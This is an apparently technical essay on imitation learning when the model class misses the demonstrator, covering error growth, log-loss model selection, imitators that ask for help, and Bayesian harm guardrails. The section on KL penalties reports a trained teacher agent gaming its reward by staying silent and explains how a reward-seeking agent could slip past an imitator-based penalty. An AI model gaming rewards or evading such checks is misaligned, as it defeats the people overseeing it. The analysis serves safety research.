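Suppose an imitator has a 1% chance of a mistake at each choice. Over 100 choices, it has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake. If it can always recover, it makes one mistake on average, but if every choice after the first mistake is also wrong, the average is 37. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2026) cites Ross and Bagnell's classical analysis, in which the total error can grow with the square of the sequence's length.

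A Bayesian imitator can also go wrong by learning from its own choices. In the earlier example of the 0.2 and 0.8 coins, weights of 1/3 and 2/3 match a demonstrator who chooses heads with probability 0.6. If the imitator keeps these weights fixed while it acts, it copies the demonstrator perfectly. If it updates them after each of its own choices, as though the demonstrator had made them, it behaves as if it had drawn one coin at the start and tossed it throughout. In runs of 100 choices, the demonstrator chooses heads between 50 and 70 times in about 97% of runs, but this imitator does so in less than 1%.

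Fixed weights are sometimes worse than updated ones. Suppose one model always turns left, another always turns right, and the demonstrator either always turns left or always turns right. An imitator with fixed weights switches direction at random, while one that updates on its own first turn keeps turning the same way.

### Measuring the error over a whole sequence

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) compares whole runs using the Hellinger distance between the distribution of the demonstrator's sequences and that of the sequences the imitator produces when it acts alone. As for a single forecast, the squared distance is the sum of squared differences between square roots of probabilities, but here the sum is over all possible sequences instead of all possible choices. The squared distance is 0 if the two distributions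 are identical and 2 if they have no sequence in common.

Under any rule that scores each possible sequence from 0 to 1, the demonstrator's and the imitator's average scores differ by at most the Hellinger distance, without the square. For example, if sequences that contain a crash score 1 and the rest score 0, a squared distance of 0.0004 means that the two crash probabilities differ by at most 0.02. The limit is tighter for things the demonstrator never does. At the same distance, the imitator does them in at most a fraction 0.0004 of its runs. Neither limit depends on H, the number of choices in a sequence.

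KL divergence over whole sequences also limits these differences, but it becomes infinite if the imitator gives zero probability to even one sequence that the demonstrator can produce. If the demonstrator produces that sequence with probability one in a million, the sequence adds only one millionth to the squared Hellinger distance.

### When the class contains the demonstrator

In the realizable case, the error need not grow with H. Rohatgi and colleagues start from a 2024 result by Foster, Block and Misra about picking the model with the lowest total log loss on n independent recorded sequences. If the class has N models and one of them is the true process, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

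squared Hellinger distance of the selected model ≤ 2 ln(N/δ)/n

With a million models, 10,000 sequences and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.0034, so the probability of any outcome is off by at most 0.058, regardless of how many choices each sequence contains.

The proof uses the ratio of two probabilities for a recorded sequence: that under a wrong model at squared distance D² from the demonstrator, and that under the demonstrator. The square root of this ratio has expected value 1 − D²/2. Over n sequences, the product of these roots has expected value (1 − D²/2)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nD²/2). By Markov's inequality, the probability that the wrong model fits the record at least as well as the true one is also at most e^(−nD²/2). Adding up these probabilities for all models too far from the demonstrator gives the bound.

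The classical analysis starts from a fixed error per choice. Here the limit applies to the whole sequence, so the average error allowed per choice falls as the sequence gets longer. This requires that the number of models, N, not grow too fast with the sequence length, H. If the designer allows ten rules at every step, the class has 10^H members and ln N grows in proportion to H.

### How log loss picks the worse model

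The proof requires the true process to be in the class, because it relies on the selected model fitting the data at least as well as the truth does. Under misspecification, the selected model only has to fit better than other wrong models. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the selected model's squared distance can then grow on the order of ε²H until it reaches a constant size, even when the best model's squared distance is at most ε².

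Their example needs only two models. Suppose the demonstrator drives a bus past 100 junctions a day and takes either the low road or the high road at each. One day in 10,000 is a flood day, when the driver takes the high road at every junction. On all other days the driver takes only the low road. Market days make up 2% of days, and the record includes what kind of day it is.

- **The flood-blind model** is right on ordinary days and market days. On flood days it takes the high road with a probability of only 0.1 at each junction.
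- **The wrong-turn model** is right on ordinary days and flood days. On market days it takes the high road at the first junction with probability 0.2, and is right at all the others.

Over 10,000 days, the flood-blind model almost certainly leaves the driver's route on the one flood day, while the wrong-turn model leaves it on 40 days, a fifth of the 200 market days. But the wrong-turn model has the lower log loss. It loses only 0.22 nats on each market day, or 44 nats over all 200, while the flood-blind model loses 2.3 nats at every junction on the flood day, or 230 nats in total.

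The table shows how the gap grows if market days become more common in proportion to the number of junctions. All figures are averages per 10,000 days.

| Junctions | Market days | Log loss, flood-blind | Log loss, wrong-turn | Days off route, flood-blind | Days off route, wrong-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 23 | 4.5 | 1 | 4 |
| 100 | 200 | 230 | 45 | 1 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,303 | 446 | 1 | 400 |

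With 100 junctions, the squared Hellinger distance is 0.0002 for the flood-blind model and 0.0042 for the wrong-turn model. A route goes wrong only once, at the first wrong turn, so the distance for a flood day stops growing at 2, while the log loss keeps growing with every junction.

A longer record makes the choice between the two models worse here. About 90% of 1,000-day records contain no flood, and the flood-blind model has the lower log loss on those. About 95% of 30,000-day records contain at least one flood, which usually gives the wrong-turn model the lower log loss.

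Neither Hellinger distance nor log loss accounts for how much harm each error does. If mishandling a flood is more than 40 times as bad as a wrong turn on a market day, the model with the lower log loss is the better one. That model handles the rare situation correctly, and its log loss is lower because the loss from getting the rare situation wrong repeats a hundred times. In the example of the clerk and the warning sign, log loss favored the model that failed in the rare situation.

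In a second example, the gap has no limit. Suppose every day without a flood is a market day, and the flood-blind model gives the high road a probability of one in ten billion at each junction on flood days. Over 10,000 days, its expected loss is 2,303 nats, against 2,231 for the wrong-turn model. In the long run, log loss therefore selects the wrong-turn model, which leaves the route on 20% of days, over the flood-blind model, which leaves it on 0.01%. With still lower probabilities, the same happens for rarer floods and for a single junction.

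Giving every option a minimum probability prevents this extreme case. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if each model gives every option a probability of at least 1/W, the selected model's squared distance is at most about H ln W times the best model's, plus terms that shrink with more data. But a minimum probability still makes the imitator do things the person never would.

### What it takes to avoid the growth

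The recorded sequences contain the information needed to pick the better model. A statistical method called the ρ-estimator uses this information by comparing the probabilities that models give to whole sequences and limiting how much any one sequence can count. For each sequence, it computes r, the square root of the ratio of a rival model's probability to the candidate's, and gives the candidate a penalty of (r − 1)/(r + 1), which always lies between −1 and 1. It then adds up the penalties against each rival and selects the candidate whose largest total is lowest.

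On the bus route with 100 junctions, a flood day now gives the flood-blind model a penalty of 1 instead of 230 nats. Each market day adds −0.056, so over 10,000 days its total relative to the wrong-turn model is about −10, and the method selects it. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the selected model's squared distance is at most a constant times the best model's, plus a term that shrinks with more data. The constant in their proof is 68, which is large but does not depend on H.

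Comparing models this way is easy for a short list. For a large class, such as all settings of a neural network, it requires finding the strongest rival for every candidate, which the authors consider impractical.

Most training methods instead add up a separate loss for each step. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any such method that must choose a model from the class suffers growth of order H in the worst case, even with unlimited data. The proof uses a guessing game in which, for example, the demonstrator always plays the same secret string of ten left-or-right choices. There are 1,024 equally likely contexts, one for each possible string. The learner picks a separate rule for each step, each a guess at the whole string. A rule works if its guess is right so far, except in the one context that matches its guess, where it fails.

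The best model uses the secret string as its guess at every step, so it fails in one context. A learner that picks the rules in order has access to the string only up to the current step and has to guess the rest. Each new choice contradicts its guess half the time. If it changes its guess only when contradicted, it makes 5.5 different guesses on average over 10 steps and fails in one context for each. Over 100 steps the average is 50.5, but there are then 2¹⁰⁰ contexts, so even the larger error is negligible. The theorem rules out a better general guarantee, but it doesn't show that the growth is serious in practice.

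For certain models of choices between two options, an efficient algorithm can reduce the growth from H to H/K by treating each block of K choices as one, but the computation required rises steeply with K. Linear autoregressive models calculate each choice's probabilities from weighted sums of fixed features of the history. For these models, if a standard cryptographic assumption holds, no efficient algorithm can do much better than growth of order H, even if its predictor lies outside the class.

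### What carries over to a Bayesian mixture

These theorems mostly concern a single selected model, but the favorable result for the realizable case has a Bayesian counterpart. The ln(1/w) bound also holds when each forecast covers a whole day, regardless of the number of junctions, and squared Hellinger distance never exceeds KL divergence. With a prior weight of one in a million on the true process, the expected squared Hellinger distance therefore averages at most 0.0014 over 10,000 days. This also holds when the imitator drives each day alone, if it updates on its own turns during the day and then returns to the weights it learned from the driver.

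The bus example also applies here. After 10,000 days with one flood and 200 market days, the log posterior odds favor the wrong-turn model by about 186 nats, so the mixture imitates almost exactly as that model does. The regret bound doesn't prevent this, because it compares log losses and the wrong-turn model has the lower log loss.

But a mixture's predictions can fall outside the class, so the guessing-game theorem does not apply to it. On the bus route, the average of the two models with the lowest log loss gives the flood-blind model 97.5% of the weight. An imitator that picks a model at random with these weights each morning and follows it all day leaves the route on about 2 days in 10,000, instead of 40. Its log loss is 4.7 nats per 10,000 days, about a tenth of the wrong-turn model's. Ordinary Bayes moves away from this average as data accumulate. A predictively oriented posterior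 would approach it if it scored the averaged forecast over whole days.

### Asking the demonstrator during learning

So far the learner has had only a fixed record. It could also act itself and ask the demonstrator about the results, which would provide data on histories the demonstrator rarely reaches.

Zhang and colleagues found that asking the demonstrator to evaluate the learner's own answers made learning neither faster nor more accurate when the learner's class contained the demonstrator. To meet that condition, they improved a language model with reinforcement learning and used it as the demonstrator for a copy of the original model. On an arithmetic puzzle and two sets of mathematics problems, the learner matched the demonstrator's accuracy by training on its recorded answers. When the recorded answers came from a source outside the learner's class, the learner fell well short of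 the demonstrator.

They also prove that learning from a fixed record can work poorly under misspecification, even when each sequence is a single choice. Suppose that 99.9% of the time the demonstrator gives a correct answer that the learner cannot reproduce, and 0.1% of the time it gives a simpler correct answer that the learner can reproduce. Only one recorded answer in a thousand is then useful. In the worst case, the number of recorded answers the learner needs grows in inverse proportion to the fraction that are useful.

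If the learner can propose its own answers and see how probable the demonstrator finds them, it can discover the simpler answer much sooner. This requires a demonstrator that can report probabilities, which another language model can do but a person usually can't. The demonstrator must also prefer good answers among those the learner can give. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the demonstrator aims two units to the left of a target's center and two units above it, with random scatter, and a shot succeeds if it lands in the upper half. A learner that can only aim along the vertical center line aims two units up and succeeds 97.7% of the time. If the learner can only aim along the rising diagonal, matching the demonstrator's height would put it too far to the right, so it aims at the center and succeeds 50% of the time.

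In a test with real models, the choice of demonstrator strongly affected the result. A small model initially scored 25.0% on competition mathematics problems. Learning from one larger model in this way raised its score to 32.8%, while learning from another raised it only to 27.1%.

Asking the demonstrator can also change which errors remain. The usual method trains the learner to give the answers the demonstrator would be most likely to give, while keeping those answers varied. For the person who sets a dial near 10 or near 20, a single bell curve trained this way would settle on one of the two numbers instead of on 15. The learner would stop choosing settings that the person never uses, but it would omit half of the person's behavior.

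These benefits concern success at a task, not resemblance to the demonstrator. Zhang and colleagues point out that the ρ-estimator already achieves the best possible guarantee on distance from a fixed record. They also compared a very large language model with a small one trained to imitate it. The two models' accuracy differed by only 5.5 percentage points, but their answer-length distributions differed by 30 points in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any set of lengths).

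Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) make a similar trade in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*. Their algorithm, OVI, queries the demonstrator for actions in situations the learner has reached. It needs a class that contains the demonstrator's value function, which gives the total reward to expect after each action if the demonstrator takes over from there, but the class need not contain the demonstrator's behavior. The value function can be much simpler than the behavior because it leaves out how the demonstrator chooses among equally good actions. Viano and colleagues prove that no method with only a fixed record can learn efficiently from this assumption alone. The assumption is still a form of realizability, and a designer may have no better reason to believe it about a person.

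Viano and colleagues tested OVI on four simulated control tasks. The demonstrator was a neural network with 64 units in each of two layers, and the learners had between 2 and 64. With 64 units, ordinary imitation from a record worked well, and so did DAgger, an older method that also asks what the demonstrator would do in situations the learner reaches. Both methods try to copy every action, and both got worse as the learner shrank, so asking the demonstrator was not enough to prevent the decline. OVI did well even with 2 units.

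In a separate artificial task, OVI quickly earned as much reward as the demonstrator, but the distance between their sequences did not fall. DAgger earned reward more slowly, but its sequences became more like the demonstrator's. OVI's result therefore gives little assurance to a designer who wants the imitator to act as the person would, including in ways that no reward captures.

The guessing-game theorem covers one method that asks the demonstrator and learns the steps in order. Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether other ways of asking could prevent the growth of order H in the distance itself.

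## Imitators that ask for help when the demonstrator is outside the class

An imitator can also ask the demonstrator for help when it does not know what the demonstrator would do. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) presents such an imitator for settings that never restart, such as dealing with clients who leave for good after a bad mistake. The imitator considers several models and tends to ask for help when they disagree.

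### How the imitator decides when to ask

At each choice, the imitator takes four steps:

1. It computes the posterior from the choices the demonstrator made. Its own choices do not count as evidence.
2. It ranks the models by posterior weight. It retains each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The designer sets the retention threshold α to a small number.
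3. It finds the lowest probability that any retained model gives each action, and takes the action itself with that probability.
4. These probabilities sum to less than one if the models disagree. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose the imitator has retained the two coins that land heads with probability 0.2 and 0.8. Across the two coins, the lowest probability is 0.2 for heads and 0.2 for tails, so the imitator picks heads and tails with probability 0.2 each and asks for help with probability 0.6. If it had retained only one coin, it would never ask.

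If the true demonstrator is among the retained models, the imitator is never more likely than the demonstrator to take a given action itself. Asking can still raise the action's total probability, because the demonstrator may take it when asked. If the demonstrator tosses the 0.8 coin, the imitator picks tails itself with probability 0.2 and asks with probability 0.6, so tails comes up with probability 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32 instead of 0.2. In general, an action's total probability is at most the demonstrator's own probability times one plus the probability of asking. The imitator therefore stays close to the demonstrator over a long run only if it asks less and less often.

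### What the theorems guarantee

Let w be the prior weight of the true demonstrator, and suppose α is well below w. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that:

- The imitator retains the true demonstrator forever with probability at least 1 − α/w.
- The expected sum, over all time, of the cube of the probability of asking is finite. The imitator may never stop asking, but its questions must become rarer.
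- While it retains the true demonstrator, the probabilities with which it acts by itself converge to the demonstrator's.
- An event that the demonstrator would almost never cause is also unlikely under the imitator. Over a fixed number of choices, the limit on its probability goes to zero as the demonstrator's probability does. This assumes that the world and the demonstrator respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it.

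The guarantee about rare events does not require any limit on how bad an event can be, which most earlier theory did.

An experiment tested the imitator on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. For each request, the agent answers four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. Each client wants a yes to each question with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 531,441 possible models of the agent, one of them true. A client quits once the answers fit some other pattern more than 100 times better than the client's own.

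With α set to 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average in 32,768 steps, and no client quit in any of the 20 runs. Clients made a request in about three eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help on roughly 4% of requests. After 1,000 steps of one run, the leading model gave one set of answers a probability of 0.22, but another retained model gave the same set 0.11, so the imitator used 0.11.

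The theorems guarantee far less than this performance. For this example, the bound on the sum of cubed probabilities is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The bound on rare events falls below 1 only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is below about e^(−6 × 10¹⁹). Cohen, Hutter and Nanda think better bounds may be possible.

A commenter on the authors' forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, pointed out that some requests for help are unavoidable. In a simple example, a million models have equal weight, and each wrong one disagrees with the demonstrator on just one decision, a different one for each model. At almost every decision, some retained model then disagrees with the demonstrator, so the imitator has to ask for help roughly a million times. An ordinary mixture would lose at most 13.8 nats in total. One of the authors replied that errors spread out this perfectly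 are implausible, at least early on, when a single observation should rule out many models.

### Where the guarantees need the true demonstrator

If the true demonstrator is outside the class, w is zero, so the limit on how often the imitator asks for help becomes infinite and the guaranteed probability of retaining the true demonstrator disappears. The other results hold only while the true demonstrator is among the retained models. Without it, the lowest probability that any retained model assigns to an action can be far above the true probability.

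The retention guarantee depends on a true model being unlikely ever to lose most of its weight. The model's prior weight divided by its posterior weight equals the mixture's probability for the record divided by the model's. Averaged over records from the true model, that ratio is at most 1, by the same cancellation that limits hypercompression, so it is unlikely ever to become large.

The cancellation fails when a model is only the closest to the demonstrator, not an exact match. If the demonstrator chooses heads with probability 0.6, the 0.8 coin is closer than the 0.2 coin. But the expected ratio of the 0.2 coin's probability to the 0.8 coin's is 0.6 × 1/4 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.75 for each toss, so the expected ratio for the whole record grows exponentially with its length.

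### Is a good approximation enough?

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that the demonstrator often can't realistically be assumed to be in the class. They suggest, without proof, that if the best approximation in the class rarely causes certain bad events, then the imitator will rarely cause them too. That would follow only if the posterior concentrates on this approximation, the imitator retains it, and the approximation is safe in the rare situations that matter.

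The posterior can fail to find the closest model in a large class, as in the classification and regression problems above. The imitator also updates the posterior only on the demonstrator's choices, and it asks for help mainly in situations where the retained models disagree. The posterior therefore favors the model that predicts best in those situations, which may not be the closest model overall.

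In the two-coin example, the imitator can drop the best approximation to the demonstrator. With equal prior weights and a threshold of one in a million, it drops a coin once ten more tosses have favored the other. If the demonstrator chooses heads with probability 0.6, this takes about 48 questions on average, and the imitator has a 1.7% chance of dropping the closer coin. That chance would be about one in a million if the 0.8 coin were exactly right, and 45% if the true probability of heads were 0.505.

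The loss is permanent because an imitator that retains only one model never asks for help again, so it never receives new evidence. Even when it retains the closer coin, it continues to choose heads 80% of the time instead of 60%.

Tempering makes the imitator less likely to drop the closer coin. At the critical learning rate of 0.29, the chance falls back below one in a million, though the imitator needs about 175 questions instead of 48. But the designer doesn't know the critical rate, and keeping the closest model does not make the imitator safe.

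A safe approximation might not be enough even if the imitator retains it. Another comment on the forum post notes that a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each action comes from a harmless model. If the approximation passes an obstacle on the left and the demonstrator passes it on the right, an imitator that starts left on its own and then asks for help could steer into the obstacle.

### The clerk and the warning sign

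The clerk from the earlier example refuses 99% of the rare requests that carry a warning sign. If every model ignores the sign, the models may disagree at first about the overall refusal rate. Once they agree on the rate, the imitator stops asking for help and approves 99% of the requests with the sign.

This failure lies in the closest model itself, which wrongly approves a request with the sign only about once in 10,000 requests. But over 10,000 requests, the chance of at least one such approval is 63% for the model and 1% for the clerk.

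Now add the sign model, which handles the sign correctly but refuses slightly too many ordinary requests. While the imitator retains both models, it behaves as follows:

| | Ordinary request | Request with the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Single-rate model refuses | 1.01% | 1.01% |
| Sign model refuses | 1.512% | 99% |
| Imitator approves by itself | 98.5% | 1% |
| Imitator refuses by itself | 1.01% | 1.01% |
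| Imitator asks the clerk | 0.5% | 98% |

This is close to ideal, since the imitator almost always asks about the dangerous requests and rarely about the others. Whether this pattern lasts depends on how the imitator gets its data.

Suppose the clerk first makes every decision for a while, a form of pre-training that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda suggest for reducing later questions. As before, the log odds shift toward the single-rate model by about 5.5 nats per 10,000 decisions. Starting from equal weights, the sign model's weight falls below a threshold of one in a million after about 25,000 decisions on average. If the clerk hands over at that point, the imitator never asks about a request with the sign, because pre-training has removed the only model that would have made it ask.

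If the imitator instead starts work at once and learns only from its questions, the result reverses. In 10,000 requests, it asks for help with roughly 50 ordinary ones and about one with the sign. The sign model loses about 0.05 nats in total on the ordinary requests and gains 4.4 on the one with the sign. It therefore overtakes the single-rate model, which the imitator drops after about 32,000 requests. The imitator then handles the sign correctly, but it also needlessly refuses about 50 requests in every 10,000.

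A lower threshold only postpones the failure after pre-training. After 100,000 decisions by the clerk, the sign model is about 55 nats behind, so α would have to be below about 10⁻²⁴ to keep the sign model. A threshold that low would also keep many other models, so the imitator would ask more questions. A designer who knows about the sign could exempt the sign model from removal, but the imitator would then keep asking questions, at a rate of about 51 per 10,000 requests.

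### Tying a reward-seeking agent to an imitator

Developers often train a language model to earn reward while penalizing its KL divergence from a model that imitates people. The penalty is meant to keep the language model from doing anything the people would not do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that the penalty can fail when the imitator is a Bayesian mixture.

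Part of the problem is that an imitator's KL divergence increases little if the imitator occasionally does something the person never does. An agent that copies the imitator exactly incurs no penalty, even when it copies those actions.

Their main theorem concerns a mixture over all computable models. For each model, the class contains a twin that predicts the same choices until some new event occurs and reward-seeking choices from then on, so no data from before the event can distinguish the two. If the event is simple to describe, the twin's program is slightly longer and its prior weight is modestly lower.

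If the twins' programs are 20 bits longer, they hold about a millionth of the weight. An agent can then switch to seeking reward after the event and incur a total penalty of only about 14 nats over its lifetime. More data helps only by making simple new events scarcer, which happens extremely slowly. The theorem requires no assumption about who produced the record, so it applies whether or not the class contains the trusted person.

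They also trained an agent based on Mixtral, a language model from December 2023, to play a teacher. It earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. With a budget of 20 nats per conversation, it learned to say nothing, because an empty exchange scored as neutral. GPT-3.5 rated its transcripts better than the original model's only 11% of the time. With a budget of 10 nats, the agent often stayed silent too, though the researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would. The experiment shows that an agent can push an imitator into a simple pattern that people rarely follow, even with a small budget. However, Mixtral is not a Bayesian mixture, and the experiment did not test whether the highest-reward behavior is generally simple.

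They propose measuring the penalty against the imitator that asks for help. While this imitator retains the true model, its probabilities never exceed the true person's, so the penalty is at least as large as one measured against the person. This guarantee requires the true person to be in the class. If the imitator has retained only the single-rate model of the clerk, an agent rewarded for approvals can approve every request with the sign and incur a penalty of 0.01 nats for each, compared with 4.6 nats if the penalty were measured against the clerk. The researchers have not tested the proposal, because nobody yet knows a practical way to compute this imitator for a language model.

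### Bounds on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same retention rule to decide whether to block an action. Its models are theories of the world, and each assigns a probability that the action causes harm. The guardrail blocks the action if this probability exceeds a limit under any retained theory.

If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, the guardrail retains the true theory forever with probability at least 1 − δ. While the true theory is retained, the highest estimate among the retained theories is never below the true probability of harm. For independent data, the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and estimated harm is provably enough on its own, eventually, to bound the true probability of harm. Both bounds require the true theory to have positive prior weight.

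Bengio and colleagues note that, if no theory is true and the data are independent, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth in KL divergence. The harm bound can still fail, because the closest theory can underestimate harm. Suppose every request with the warning sign is fraudulent and no other request is. Theories that ignore the sign give every request the same 0.01% chance of fraud, so any limit on that chance either allows all requests or blocks them all.

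*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a guardrail that withholds a prediction if giving it, rather than abstaining, would raise the estimated log odds of harm by more than a threshold. The designer sets the threshold conservatively to allow for estimation error. This can cover small errors, but it cannot separate two kinds of request that receive the same estimate.

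Bengio and colleagues' bound could hold even if none of the theories were true, as long as at least one retained theory were pessimistic enough about the action in question. That theory could be wrong about everything else, but it would have to predict ordinary data well enough for the guardrail to retain it.

Their experiment did not test this, because the true reward pattern was always among the 1,024 candidates. An agent chose repeatedly among ten options, and an episode ended in an explosion if a reward was too high. With a very low α, the guardrail blocked almost everything. With α near 1, it blocked little and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a simpler guardrail that averages the theories' harm estimates.

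### Asking without a true model in the class

Any rule for when to ask for help needs some assumptions to work. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, any algorithm either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. They also give an algorithm whose rate of asking goes to zero when the mentor's behavior belongs to a class that is learnable in a standard sense.

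An imitator can rely less on disagreement between models by asking for help when a situation is unfamiliar. The algorithm in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) looks for a recorded situation, close enough to the current one, in which the mentor took the proposed action, and asks for help if there is none. It could ask before approving a request with the sign even if its models did not use the sign, as long as the distance measure gave the sign enough weight. Its guarantee still assumes a learnable class.

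*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) replaces the assumption that the class contains a true model with a measure of how wrong the class is. The learner has full demonstrations from a training environment and recordings from a test environment that show the situations the same expert encountered but not the expert's actions. It follows one rule and stops when any of a small set of other rules, called validators, gives a different action. In the misspecified version, validators may contradict some demonstrations, at a penalty.

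Let Δ be the probability that the best rule in the class departs from the expert at least once in a run, measured in the environment where that probability is higher. With unlimited data, their formula puts upper limits on the rate of stopping in the training environment and on the expected extra cost before stopping, as a share of the largest possible cost of a run. Both limits grow with the square root of Δ, so they are about 6% if Δ is 0.01% and about 60% if Δ is 1%.

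A simpler clerk might always approve ordinary requests and always refuse those with the sign. A rule that ignores the sign differs from this clerk in about 1% of runs of 100 requests, so the guarantee is weak even here. It also covers only experts and rules that never choose at random, and it concerns average loss, so a rare disaster counts in proportion to how often it happens.

A simplified version worked well when the validators could disagree. Across five simulated tasks, handing over to the expert recovered between 51% and 99.8% of the gap between plain imitation and the expert, and the learner stopped in at most about 6% of training runs. In a walking task, using retrained copies of the learner as validators recovered only 16% of the gap, compared with 51% for validators trained to disagree with the learner on the test recordings. In one version of the Atari game Freeway, the expert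 took the same action in every training situation, and the retrained copies never triggered a stop, which is the same failure as in a class where every model ignores the sign.

### Checking whether any model explains the person

The imitator can also measure how well its best model explains the person's behavior, instead of comparing the models with one another. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) does this for a robot arm that learns from people pushing it. Suppose the arm is carrying a cup and someone pushes it away from their body, but the robot considers only the cup's angle and distance from the table. An ordinary learner may conclude that the person wants the cup closer to the table.

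The robot estimates how efficiently a person's push produced the observed change. Someone who wanted the cup lower would push straight down, so a mostly sideways push suggests some other aim, and the robot learns little from it. In a study with 12 participants, this method significantly reduced errors when people corrected something outside the robot's class, and made no significant difference when they corrected something inside it.

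*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to full demonstrations. The robot estimates the person's goal and a confidence level β, which is high when the person's actions closely follow the goal and zero when they look random. If the most probable β is low for every goal the robot considers, it can stop and ask for help. In one example, a simulated person kept a cup away from their body, a goal the robot did not consider. The posterior spread almost evenly over the robot's goals, at the lowest values of β.

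Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can still mistake misspecification for slight noise, especially if its class is flexible. The clerk is an example, because the single-rate model predicts about one refusal in 100 requests. A refusal caused by the sign therefore looks like any other, and the model fits almost perfectly overall.

The misfit is obvious when the designer looks at the requests with the sign separately. If the clerk refuses the first three, the single-rate model gives that outcome a probability of about one in a million. Even if the designer checked 300 database columns for patterns this unlikely, the chance of finding one by coincidence would be at most about 0.03%. It takes about 30,000 decisions for three requests with the sign to appear, whereas detecting the overall gap in log loss would take millions. The designer could then have the imitator ask about every request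 with the sign, roughly one question per 10,000 requests, without needing a model that predicts the clerk's answer.
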